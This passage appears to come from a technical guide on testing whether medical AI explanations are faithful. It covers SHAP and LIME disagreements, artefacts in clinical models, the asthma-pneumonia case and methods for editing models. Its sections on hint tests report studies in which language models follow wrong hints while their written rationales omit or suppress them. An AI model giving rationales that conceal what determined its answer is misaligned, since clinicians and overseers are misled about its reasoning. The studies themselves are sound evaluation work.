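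For the deterioration score, a tester could add a meaningless code to the records of patients who deteriorated, retrain the score and check that the code appears near the top of the list. A second copy, trained on records where the code is unrelated to the outcome, would show whether the explanation raises false alarms. The test covers only artefacts somebody has thought of, and a planted code is easier to detect than most natural ones. The 3 a.m. blood test is a harder case because it carries some information about how ill the patient is.

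### When two attribution methods disagree

Two standard methods can give different reasons for the same output. For the intensive-care patient, only one of the two lists included the triggering vital sign. Such differences arise partly because methods define importance differently. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples: the most important feature may be the one with the steepest gradient, the largest coefficient in a simple model fitted near the input, or the largest share under SHAP's rules.

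Suppose a model adds 0.4 in log-odds for each unit of lactate up to 4, after which the effect levels off, and a patient has a lactate of 6. LIME fits its simple model to values close to 6, where the predicted risk doesn't change with lactate, and gives lactate an importance of zero. SHAP compares the patient with a set of reference patients. If their lactate is 1, lactate gets 0.4 × (4 − 1) = +1.2. Both results are correct, because a slightly lower lactate would leave this patient's predicted risk unchanged, but lactate still explains much of why it is higher than the reference patients' risk.

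SHAP's figure also depends on the choice of reference patients. If they are in intensive care and have a lactate of 3, the figure for the same patient falls to +0.4. Software usually estimates SHAP values from a random sample of combinations, which can add to the disagreement. Martens and colleagues describe a loan applicant for whom two runs with different random seeds pick out different factors.

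A tester should run each method several times, taking larger samples if the ranking keeps changing, and then give both methods the same reference patients. If the methods still disagree, the tester can change the disputed factor, first by a small amount and then all the way to the reference value, and rerun the model each time. In the intensive-care case, the tester would replace the missing vital sign with a normal reading to see whether the warning disappears. If it does, a list without that sign has left out something the warning depended on.

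When both lists pass, as they do for lactate, the choice between them depends on the user's question. A doctor who wants to know why this patient stands out on the ward needs the comparison with other patients, while a developer who wants to know whether a small measurement error could cancel an alert needs the local result. The list the clinician sees should be labeled with the comparison it makes. Choosing the list that clinicians find more convincing would select for plausibility.

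### Tests for written rationales

A written rationale contains no scores to check, but a tester can still change the input. The tester can remove a step of the stated reasoning, or the evidence it cites, and see whether the answer changes. The tester can also add a cue that should not affect the answer, such as a line stating that the answer is B. If the cue changes the answer but the rationale gives only medical reasons, the rationale has left out a cause of the answer.

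Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, applied these ideas to three closed models, meaning models whose weights are not public. They first presented the work in 2025. Their test set was 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and they ran three probes:

- **Removal.** Each model gave its answer with up to five reasoning steps, each quoting a phrase from the question. The researchers blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked again.
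- **Position.** They showed each model three example questions whose correct answer was always option B, then a question whose correct answer was elsewhere.
- **Hint.** They added a line naming an option as the correct answer. In one version the hint was right and in another it was wrong.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removals | 92% | 86% | 89% |
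| Average accuracy after one removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Chose B when the examples wrongly pointed to it | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Followed a wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Rationales that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Removing stated steps changed the answer only about one time in ten, so Afolabi and colleagues concluded that many of the steps had not determined the answer. Average accuracy fell for all three models when steps were removed, although the researchers argued that removals helped more often than they hurt. For ChatGPT-5, removals corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones, but the model had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, so removals spoiled more answers than they corrected.

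The low rate of change is also hard to interpret. In one question, a baby boy with silver hair has repeated infections and unusual white blood cells. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned that bacterial infections had put him in hospital several times. A doctor would give the same diagnosis without the missing phrase. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, note that removing a single step cannot show whether the step was unnecessary or redundant. They also warn that a changed answer does not by itself prove that the explanation was faithful. Their review, revised in October 2026, found no other clinical study that removes steps in this way.

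The position probe had almost no effect on the answers. No rationale mentioned the position of the options, and none needed to.

The hints produced much stronger evidence. Wrong hints cut accuracy by at least 65 percentage points, and two of the three models never mentioned them. Claude mentioned them about half the time, but followed them just as often when it mentioned them as when it did not. The researchers searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler admissions. A model trained to follow instructions can be expected to accept a user's hint, but clinicians have a problem when the rationale conceals this. If a referral letter suggests a diagnosis and the model adopts it but cites only the symptoms, the doctor will believe they have an independent second opinion.

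*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a different test, which covers ordinary details in a question, such as a test result or the patient's age. It compares each detail's actual effect on the model's answer with the effect that the explanation implied. On medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, where 1 would mean close agreement. The intervals are too wide to rank the models (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), but none of the three scores is high. In *LExT* (2025), the specialised medical models BioMistral and MMed-Llama3 also did poorly on faithfulness, although their explanations were highly plausible.

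### Cue tests on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long working text before they answer, but this text does not always mention what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 such models on 498 general-knowledge and science questions with six types of hint. It counted only the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, so a model that didn't mention the hint had left out something that affected its answer. The share of these cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In an earlier test by other researchers, the figures were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

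A model's training method predicted its faithfulness rate better than its size did. The type of hint mattered too. Across all models, the rate was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion. This is worrying for hospitals, where a question may well include a senior colleague's view.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it. The difference could also arise because final answers are shorter, or because a model may repeat a hint in its working without admitting that the hint determined its answer. Whatever the reason, clinicians often see only the final answer, so testers should run the cue test on the text clinicians will read.

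The rates also depend on how researchers detect an acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three detection methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A hospital comparing two models should use the same detection method for both.

Some scores labelled as faithfulness measure how well an explanation agrees with human judgement. Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, found that eight people could not tell faithful explanations of hate-speech decisions from unfaithful ones. But he judged faithfulness by comparing each explanation with words that human annotators had marked, and the model could have used quite different words.

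### How a language model adds two numbers

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had worked this out, it described the schoolbook method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

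The researchers found two parallel paths inside the model. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to produce the last digit of the answer, 5. Together they gave 95, and neither path carried a 1. To check that the last-digit path mattered, the researchers applied a deletion test inside the model during a related task, predicting the year in a citation. They replaced the internal feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

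Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns in training to explain arithmetic by imitating human-written explanations, but has to learn to do arithmetic directly and develops its own methods. Other language models also add in unexpected ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, much like turning the hands of a clock.

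In this case, the unfaithful explanation is the one users expect. A teacher would accept the schoolbook method and would probably question the two-path account. The schoolbook method is still a valid way to check the answer, so it does no harm to someone who only wants to know whether 95 is right. But it would mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes, because a model that combines an estimate with a last digit makes different errors from a person who forgets to carry a 1. Similarly, a rationale that repeats a treatment guideline may not help a doctor predict which patients the model will misjudge.

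A cue test would not have caught this because the question contained no cue. Removing steps from the explanation would not have caught it either, because the model wrote the explanation after giving the answer. Steps that a model writes before answering can influence the result, but they are not always faithful either. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers saw it compute the square root of 64 internally, as its written steps stated. When it had to find the cosine of a large number and the user suggested an answer, it worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote steps that led to it.

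The same research includes a medical example in which the model's explanation was faithful. The model read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and suggested asking her about visual disturbances. It gave pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. The researchers found that the model represented pre-eclampsia internally before it used the word. When they suppressed that representation, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

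Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes several hours of human work. The method also requires access to the model's internals. A hospital that uses a closed model through its supplier lacks that access, so it can only test the model's rationales by changing the input.

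## Finding the cause when a faithful explanation contradicts the user

A user may object to an explanation even after tests have shown that it describes the model correctly, as a doctor might object to the 3 a.m. blood test in the invented deterioration score. The fault could be in the model, the training data, the wording of the list or the doctor's own beliefs. These faults need different remedies, so a developer should find the cause before changing anything. The table gives five possible causes, and a conflict can have more than one.

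| Cause | What the user might see | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on an artefact | A heatmap marks ink on the skin beside a mole | Add and remove the feature on otherwise identical inputs, then test the model where the feature has no link with the disease |
| The model relies on a real signal that the user does not know | A white cell count within the normal range raises the risk | Look for the same association in independent data |
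| The model predicts something other than the user assumes | Asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia | Find out which outcome the model predicts and what care patients received before it |
| The explanation uses terms in which the user does not reason | A blood urea level of 0 lowers the risk | Look at the raw values or images behind the term |
| The user is mistaken | The system flags a cardiac arrest that the user has not recognised | Take past cases in which user and model disagreed, and count how often each was right |

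### Artefacts

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists artefacts that researchers have documented in medical images, including the hospital that took an X-ray, the maker of an MRI scanner, the letters that mark left and right on a film, chest drains, and surgeons' ink marks on the skin. Some of these are present because a doctor had already made a judgement about the patient. A patient has a chest drain because a doctor found something wrong, and dermatologists often ink a mole because they plan to biopsy it.

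*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how OpenFlamingo, an open model that takes images and text, distinguishes malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The method tries tens of thousands of words and ranks the visual concepts that most affect the model's answer. Ink was one of the features that raised the model's estimated probability of cancer. To confirm this, the researchers drew blue and purple dots on generated images of plain skin, and the estimated probability rose.

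The effect depended on whether the prompt contained example cases. The dots raised the probability on both light and dark skin when it contained none, but only on dark skin when it contained some. A hospital should therefore run this check with the prompt it will use and on every group of patients it treats.

A test of whether a model uses a feature should change the feature itself rather than rely on correlations. Janizek and colleagues describe a hospital that audits a sound pneumonia model on its own X-rays, where a marker in the corner usually accompanies pneumonia. The model's positive answers will coincide with the marker even though the model ignores it. They reproduced the problem with 60 models trained on simple artificial images, in which a misleading feature was linked to one answer in training and the opposite answer in the test. A method based on correlations alone got the direction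 of the feature's effect right for 18% of the models. Their own method, which measures how the model responds internally, got it right for 92%. That method requires access to the model's internals, but anyone who can run a model can change its input, for example by adding ink to a photograph.

If changing a feature changes the output, the model uses that feature. Someone who knows the clinic where the model will be used must then decide whether the feature carries the same information there as in the training data. For example, a family doctor who photographs a mole has usually not inked it, so the absence of ink is not evidence about the mole. A model that has learned to associate ink with cancer may still give that patient a lower probability of cancer.

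### Real signals and the timing of tests

A blood test at 3 a.m. also reflects somebody's judgement, but here the judgement may be legitimate evidence, because a worried colleague on the same ward ordered the test before the score made its prediction. In the Boston study described earlier, Agniel and colleagues measured how informative such decisions are. They first ignored test results and checked only whether having a test was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. They found an association for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these, and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests from routine check-ups.

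The interval between tests was especially informative. Among patients who had a normal white cell count and had last been tested less than a day earlier, 78.9% survived for three years. Among patients last tested at least a year earlier, 97.4% of those with an abnormally low count survived that long, as did 95.3% of those with an abnormally high count. Doctors seldom repeat the test within a day unless they think the patient is ill.

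Much of the advantage of timing over results came from the interval between tests. Timing predicted survival better for 118 of 174 tests in models of two consecutive tests, which could use the time between them. With only one test, timing and results were about equally useful. The result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests, and the hour of the day was the best for 104. The better predictor also varied by test, with timing better for the white cell count and the result better for lactate. A developer might therefore try to improve the invented score by replacing the hour of the blood test with the time since the last one.

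Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using only age, sex, race and one kind of test in each, so a test order may have stood in for diagnoses and medicines that a fuller model would include. Some laboratory values also vary with the time of day for biological reasons. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a testing pattern to biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* recounts how some attributed a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of it arose because staff sampled the sicker patients more often.

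To check the 3 a.m. factor, a developer could compare patients with similar breathing rates and lactate levels and see whether those tested at night deteriorated more often. The developer would need to repeat the comparison on each ward, because night-time tests are routine on some. Developers can also measure how much a model depends on the overall pattern of testing, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* did for a cancer model.

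A test result can also signal risk in a way that doctors don't expect. *White cell count in the normal range and short-term and long-term mortality* found that counts within the normal range were associated with mortality in both England and New Zealand, most strongly in the first six months. The two countries differ in their ethnic mix and in the gaps in their records, so a quirk of one record system is unlikely to explain the association. A doctor who sees a normal white cell count listed as a reason for higher risk may well suspect an error, but the agreement between the countries is a reason to take the count seriously as a warning sign, even though it does not show that white cells cause the deaths.

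### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known conflict between a model and medical knowledge began in the mid-1990s, when several American institutions ran a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which aimed to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, they scored 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

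Another team in the project was training a system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), a later account, describes taking the rule to the project's doctors. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma tend to watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted those with pneumonia at once, often directly to intensive care. The care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

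The rule was faithful, since the readable rules were the model itself, and it was accurate about the past. The danger came from its planned use. The model estimated the risk of death under usual care, which for these patients meant intensive care, but the hospital would have used that estimate to decide whether they needed care at all.

Some invented figures show the size of the error. Suppose that 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, and that 25% would die at home:

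P(death | asthma, usual care) = 6%

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 25%

A model trained on the hospital's records will learn the risk these patients face with usual care. If the hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, these patients will go home, where their risk is 25%. Testing the model on more of the hospital's past patients would not reveal the problem, because they too received the usual care.

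The doctors' two reasons have different consequences, although the accounts of the project do not separate them. If patients with asthma did well because they came early, they were less ill on arrival and would keep some of that advantage wherever the hospital treated them. If they did well because of intensive care, they would lose the advantage if treated at home. A developer who finds such a factor should compare patients on both how ill they were on arrival and what treatment they received afterwards.

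The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network but could not tell what else the network had learned. For example, it might have assigned a low risk to pregnant women because they too receive prompt treatment. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them change just the asthma weight.

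Two decades later, the researchers trained a readable additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, and it again assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Because each factor has its own term, the researchers could remove or reverse the asthma term without changing the others. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before changing those terms.

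The shape of a term can also suggest a cause. In this model, the risk rises with age, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement, which can change a person's insurance and how soon they see a doctor. The second might mean doctors treat the very old differently. Either could also be noise. Caruana (2022) warns that jumps at round numbers nearly always come from human behaviour or policy, so a doctor who sees one should not look first for a biological reason.

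Whether the original model is correct depends on its use. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting how many patients will die under current practice should keep the asthma term, because it makes the forecast more accurate. Martens and colleagues make a related distinction for loans between "Why did the system refuse me credit?" and "Why am I not creditworthy?" A faithful explanation answers only the first question. Users need to know which outcome the model predicts, and under what treatment, before they can treat a surprising factor as evidence for or against the model.

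### Unfamiliar terms

Sometimes the user would accept the reason if it were worded differently. In the pneumonia data, most patients had a blood urea level of 0, which makes no sense as a measurement. The 0 meant that staff had not measured the level or had assumed it was normal. The model assigned these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well. A doctor puzzled by "urea 0, lowers risk" in a list of reasons would understand "urea not tested, lowers risk".

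The same code hid a gap in the heart rate data. Caruana and colleagues noticed that the model's curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, so they checked the data and found no values in that range. 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, apparently because every rate in the range was considered normal and recorded as 0.

Automatically assigned names can mislead in a similar way. The method Janizek and colleagues used labelled the ink "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", a medical term for bleeding under the skin. A dermatologist might have accepted the second label as a sensible reason to suspect disease and missed the artefact. The researchers discovered the mistake by looking at the photographs that best matched each label. In a test on chest X-rays, the label "wiring" turned out to mean pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which show that a doctor was already concerned about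 the patient.

### When the user is mistaken

Experts can be wrong, and a model whose output always matched their judgement would be of little use. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter et al., 2022) discusses a system in Copenhagen that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of arrests unaided. On recordings of past calls, the system recognised more arrests than the dispatchers had, and recognised them sooner, sometimes by minutes. Each minute without chest compressions reduces the patient's chance of survival.

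A randomised trial confirmed the system's performance but found no significant difference between dispatchers who received its alerts and those who did not. The dispatchers knew how well the system had performed, yet seldom responded adequately to its alerts. They saw no explanation, so the conflict was over the system's answer, not its reasons. Amann and colleagues suggest that the missing explanation and the many false alarms contributed to the dispatchers' distrust.

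False alarms make it hard to tell from a single case whether the user or the system is mistaken. Fewer than 1% of the calls concern a cardiac arrest. If 10 calls in 1,000 do, and a system wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it will produce about 30 false alarms for at most 10 correct ones. A dispatcher who doubts an alert will then usually be right, even though ignoring every alert would lead to deaths. A fair comparison of users and the system covers many past disagreements and gives more weight to a missed arrest than to an unnecessary question to the caller. It uses the answers users gave before they saw the system's, because otherwise the system's successes would be counted as theirs.

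### How much a surprise should count

A surprising explanation is evidence of an artefact, but the other causes can produce one too. An invented example shows how to weigh it. Suppose that 10% of the models offered to a hospital rely on an artefact. A doctor who looks at an explanation finds it surprising for 70% of these models and for 20% of the sound ones. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a model relies on an artefact:

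P(artefact | surprise) = (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%

P(artefact | no surprise) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

Out of 1,000 such models, 250 would surprise the doctor, and 180 of those would be sound. A surprise nearly triples the chance of an artefact, which justifies an investigation. But rejecting every surprising model would discard far more sound models than faulty ones.

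The calculation assumes that the hospital knows these three rates, but in practice it can only estimate them. It also assumes that the explanations are faithful and that the doctor reads them even when the model gives the expected answer. Finally, it covers only one explanation per model. A surprising explanation for a second patient would raise the chance from 28% to about 58% if it were independent evidence. But it will often involve the same factor as the first, and then it adds little.

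The 4% figure is too reassuring, because the 70% depends on the kind of artefact. A hospital might estimate that rate by planting visible tags in training images and counting how often doctors notice them, but the result would not apply to artefacts that people cannot readily see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes networks that pick up such cues in medical images, including cues to a patient's age, sex or race. A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced a model but not which features within them it used, so a model that relied on one of these cues within the lungs could produce an ordinary heatmap.

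An artefact of this kind surprises the doctor in 20% of cases, the same rate as a sound model. The chance of an artefact after an unsurprising explanation is then 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. This is the same as before the doctor saw the explanation, so the explanation provides no reassurance.

The user study by Adebayo and colleagues, who planted the artefacts described earlier, suggests that this problem occurs in practice. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a warning about artefacts, people who saw heatmaps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the sound one a 4. People who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a 4, so the heatmaps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. People who were warned and saw heatmaps still gave it a 3.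 The rating fell to 2 only among people who were warned and saw a different kind of explanation, which scores how much the model depends on named concepts. That method can reveal an artefact only if somebody has included it in the list of concepts.

### Is Ignorance Bliss?

An unfaithful explanation is no evidence about the model, whether it looks surprising or familiar, so the doctor's estimate should stay at 10%. Han and colleagues' experiment with doctors and computer science students, mentioned earlier, tested whether people treat explanations this way. It separately varied whether a heatmap was faithful to the model and whether the heatmap agreed with what an expert would look for.

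All participants worked on three tasks. The first was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, and the researchers taught only the students how. The second was to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, and the researchers taught both groups. The third was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers taught neither group this task, so only the doctors had the relevant knowledge.

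In each task, participants classified four images themselves, then rated the model behind each heatmap from -2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The four heatmaps covered every combination of a very high or very low faithfulness score with a relevant or irrelevant highlighted region. The researchers had drawn the heatmaps by hand and made up the scores, and they told participants that every model was 97% accurate. The table shows how much each change raised the average rating on the X-ray task.

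| Change | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, high score | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, low score | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| High instead of low score, relevant region | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| High instead of low score, irrelevant region | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Only the doctors' first two figures were statistically significant after correction for the study's 36 tests. The second is worrying because the doctors rated the model more than a point higher when the heatmap marked the diseased area, even though a faithfulness score close to zero meant that the heatmap did not describe the model. They were judging the model's reasoning by a picture unrelated to it. One doctor wrote that the heatmap was "more important than any F value stats", the F value being the faithfulness score.

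The doctors may not have ignored the score completely. When the region was relevant, a high score raised their rating by 0.82 (p = 0.0026), which narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold of about 0.0014 (misprinted in the paper as 0.0001). The paper's other conclusion, that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, has less support. The score barely affected the students' ratings on the X-rays. Its only significant effect was in the butterfly-sexing task, where it raised the untaught group's ratings by 0.8 when the heatmap marked an irrelevant region.

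That untaught group was the doctors. They paid attention to the score when they knew nothing about the subject, and much less when they did. After a short lesson on butterflies, the students also judged the models mainly by whether the heatmap marked the right part of the wing. Medical training therefore isn't the source of the problem, and warning doctors about a professional bias wouldn't address it. Anyone who knows what a good reason looks like tends to judge the reason first and may never ask whether the model actually used it.

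The participants were choosing models, not treating patients, and real faithfulness scores are seldom as extreme as 0.05 or 0.95. A score of 0.6 would be harder to interpret, and people might well give it even less weight. Developers can spare users this judgement by testing explanations for faithfulness beforehand and withholding those that fail. If one of the remaining explanations surprises a clinician, they are at least reacting to how the model works.

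## Correcting the model, the explanation or the user's expectation

The reason a faithful explanation conflicts with a user's expectation suggests what to correct. If the model relies on an artefact, or predicts outcomes under a treatment the patient will not receive, the developer should change the model. If the user would accept the reason in different words, the developer should reword the explanation. If the model has picked up a real signal that the user does not know about, or the user has a fact wrong, the user's expectation should change. The wrong correction can make matters worse. For example, if the model relies on an artefact and the developer only rewords the explanation to sound medical, the fault remains and the user no longer has a reason to suspect it.

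### Editing one term

Additive models are the easiest to correct because each factor has its own term. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that draws each term as a curve and lets doctors and data scientists reshape it. A doctor on the team used it to edit a model that was trained on the records of 26,564 children and predicts which children should receive treatment for sepsis. The temperature curve had a peak near 96°F, so the model rated a child at 96°F as sicker than one at 95°F. Nothing in physiology explains this, so the doctor replaced the peak with a straight line.

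An edit can also remove a real signal. In the same model, the predicted risk hardly changed across a range of moderately fast breathing. The doctor kept this plateau rather than replacing it with a tidier straight line, because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at those rates and seldom need treatment for sepsis. The team changed the model only as much as needed to stop the predicted risk from falling as breathing got faster.

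The team also edited the pneumonia model described earlier, which predicted about the same risk for patients over 100 as for people 30 years younger. Raising that part of the risk curve affected 28 patients in the sample, turned two correct predictions into false alarms and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The program also showed that the edit mostly affected women, who live longer. The test records contain the same pattern that the doctors distrust, so even a good edit can be expected to lower accuracy on them somewhat, and that accuracy cannot show whether the edit was right.

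The team set the asthma term to zero, so the model treats patients with asthma like otherwise similar patients. This removes a dangerous answer but doesn't make the prediction correct. In the invented figures used earlier, 25% of patients with asthma would die if sent home. If 11% of similar patients without asthma die, which is roughly the rate in the dataset, the edited model will predict 11% for patients with asthma too.

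People also disagree about what needs editing. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to examine a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt looked slightly less likely to repay. Five said the pattern made sense because such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five removed it anyway, and one explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Two participants said they already had to remove odd patterns at work, because lenders must explain refusals and some reasons would make no sense to applicants. One participant feared that anyone in charge of a model could add whatever relationship they liked. GAM Changer records every edit with a message explaining why it was made, which helps auditors but does not prevent bad edits.

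### When another feature takes over

Deleting a feature before training is riskier than editing its term afterwards, because a correlated feature can take its place. Suppose the invented deterioration score can also use a record of whether nurses checked the patient every hour, but gives it no weight. Of the patients with hourly checks, 80% also had a blood test at night, compared with 5% of the others. If a developer deletes the 3 a.m. test and retrains the score, the hourly checks become the best remaining sign that the patient had one. In a simple linear model, their new weight would be the test's old weight times the difference between the two rates:

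0.8 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.6

A log-odds model behaves roughly the same way. If this patient had hourly checks and the other terms stay the same, the total is 0.1 and the risk is 52%, so the alert remains. The entry the doctor objected to is gone, but a less conspicuous one now adds most of what that entry added to the total.

If the developer trains the score with the 3 a.m. test and then sets that term to zero, the hourly checks still have no weight and the risk falls to 38%. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, recommends keeping the problematic feature during training, then deleting or editing its term. This works less well when several features have shared the influence from the start. In the pneumonia data, an obstructed airway also lowered the predicted risk, so editing only the asthma term may leave part of the problem.

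A neural network has no separate term to edit. For the asthma problem, Caruana and colleagues list three alternatives: retrain without the asthma patients, remove asthma from the inputs, or relabel all asthma patients as deaths, which confuses receiving care with dying. Removing asthma from the inputs risks letting other inputs take over its effect, as just described.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, use a small example to show how deleting one misleading feature can make a model rely more on another. The model has to produce the value 2 from one genuine feature and two misleading ones, all equal to 1 in the only informative training case. Many sets of weights would fit, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, giving each feature a weight of 2/3. If a developer deletes one misleading feature,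 the remaining two get a weight of 1 each, so the model relies 50% more on the misleading feature that is left.

Similar effects appeared in a network that judged whether celebrities in photographs wore lipstick, with earrings as the misleading feature. Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%, but accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people who wore only earrings and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for those who wore both earrings and lipstick. Removing another misleading feature, hair colour, while keeping the earrings feature lowered accuracy for the earrings-only group from 37.0% to 33.3%. A hospital that removes a feature should therefore compare results for each group of patients.

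Khani and Liang also tested a way to recover the lost accuracy. The original model labels a large set of new examples, and a second model learns to reproduce those labels without the misleading feature. On the lipstick task, this brought overall accuracy back to 83.2%. In the theoretical version, changing the feature no longer changes the output. The drawback for a hospital is that every patient still gets exactly the same score as before, because the second model learns to reconstruct the missing feature from the others.

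Larger image models have the same difficulty. Li (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others, even with methods designed to combat shortcuts. Developers should therefore repeat the tests for other shortcuts after every correction.

A developer can also weaken a feature without deleting it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes a method for adjusting a proxy, a feature that stands in for some other characteristic, until a statistical test no longer identifies it as one. On synthetic data, the more predictive proxies kept 68% to 90% of their benefit. The method might suit the 3 a.m. test, which reflects both a colleague's worry and the ward's routine, but nobody has shown that it can separate the two in hospital records.

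### Penalising forbidden reasons during training

A developer can discourage a neural network from using a feature while it is still learning. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this by adding a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Their loss is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ | For each case n and possible answer k, y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and ŷ is the probability the model gives it. The sum shrinks as correct answers get more probability. |
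| Right reasons | λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² | A is 1 where someone has marked feature j as irrelevant to case n, and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that feature. |
| Regularisation | λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ² | The θs are the model's weights, and this part keeps them small. |

The deterioration score shows how the second part works. For a model with two possible answers, the derivative is the feature's weight times (1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability. If a doctor marks the 3 a.m. test as irrelevant, this patient adds (0.8 × −0.15)², or about 0.014, to the penalty before it is multiplied by λ₁. If the patient does deteriorate, the first part is −log 0.57, or about 0.55. The penalty would hardly matter with λ₁ at 1, and λ₁ would have to be about 40 for the two parts to be equal.

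Ross and colleagues recommend roughly that balance. Developers usually choose such settings by trying several and keeping the most accurate on held-out data. But held-out data usually contain the same artefact, so this method would favour no penalty. If λ₁ is far too large, training gives too little weight to correct answers, and the model does no better than guessing.

They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the penalty raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same as that of a network trained on images without squares.

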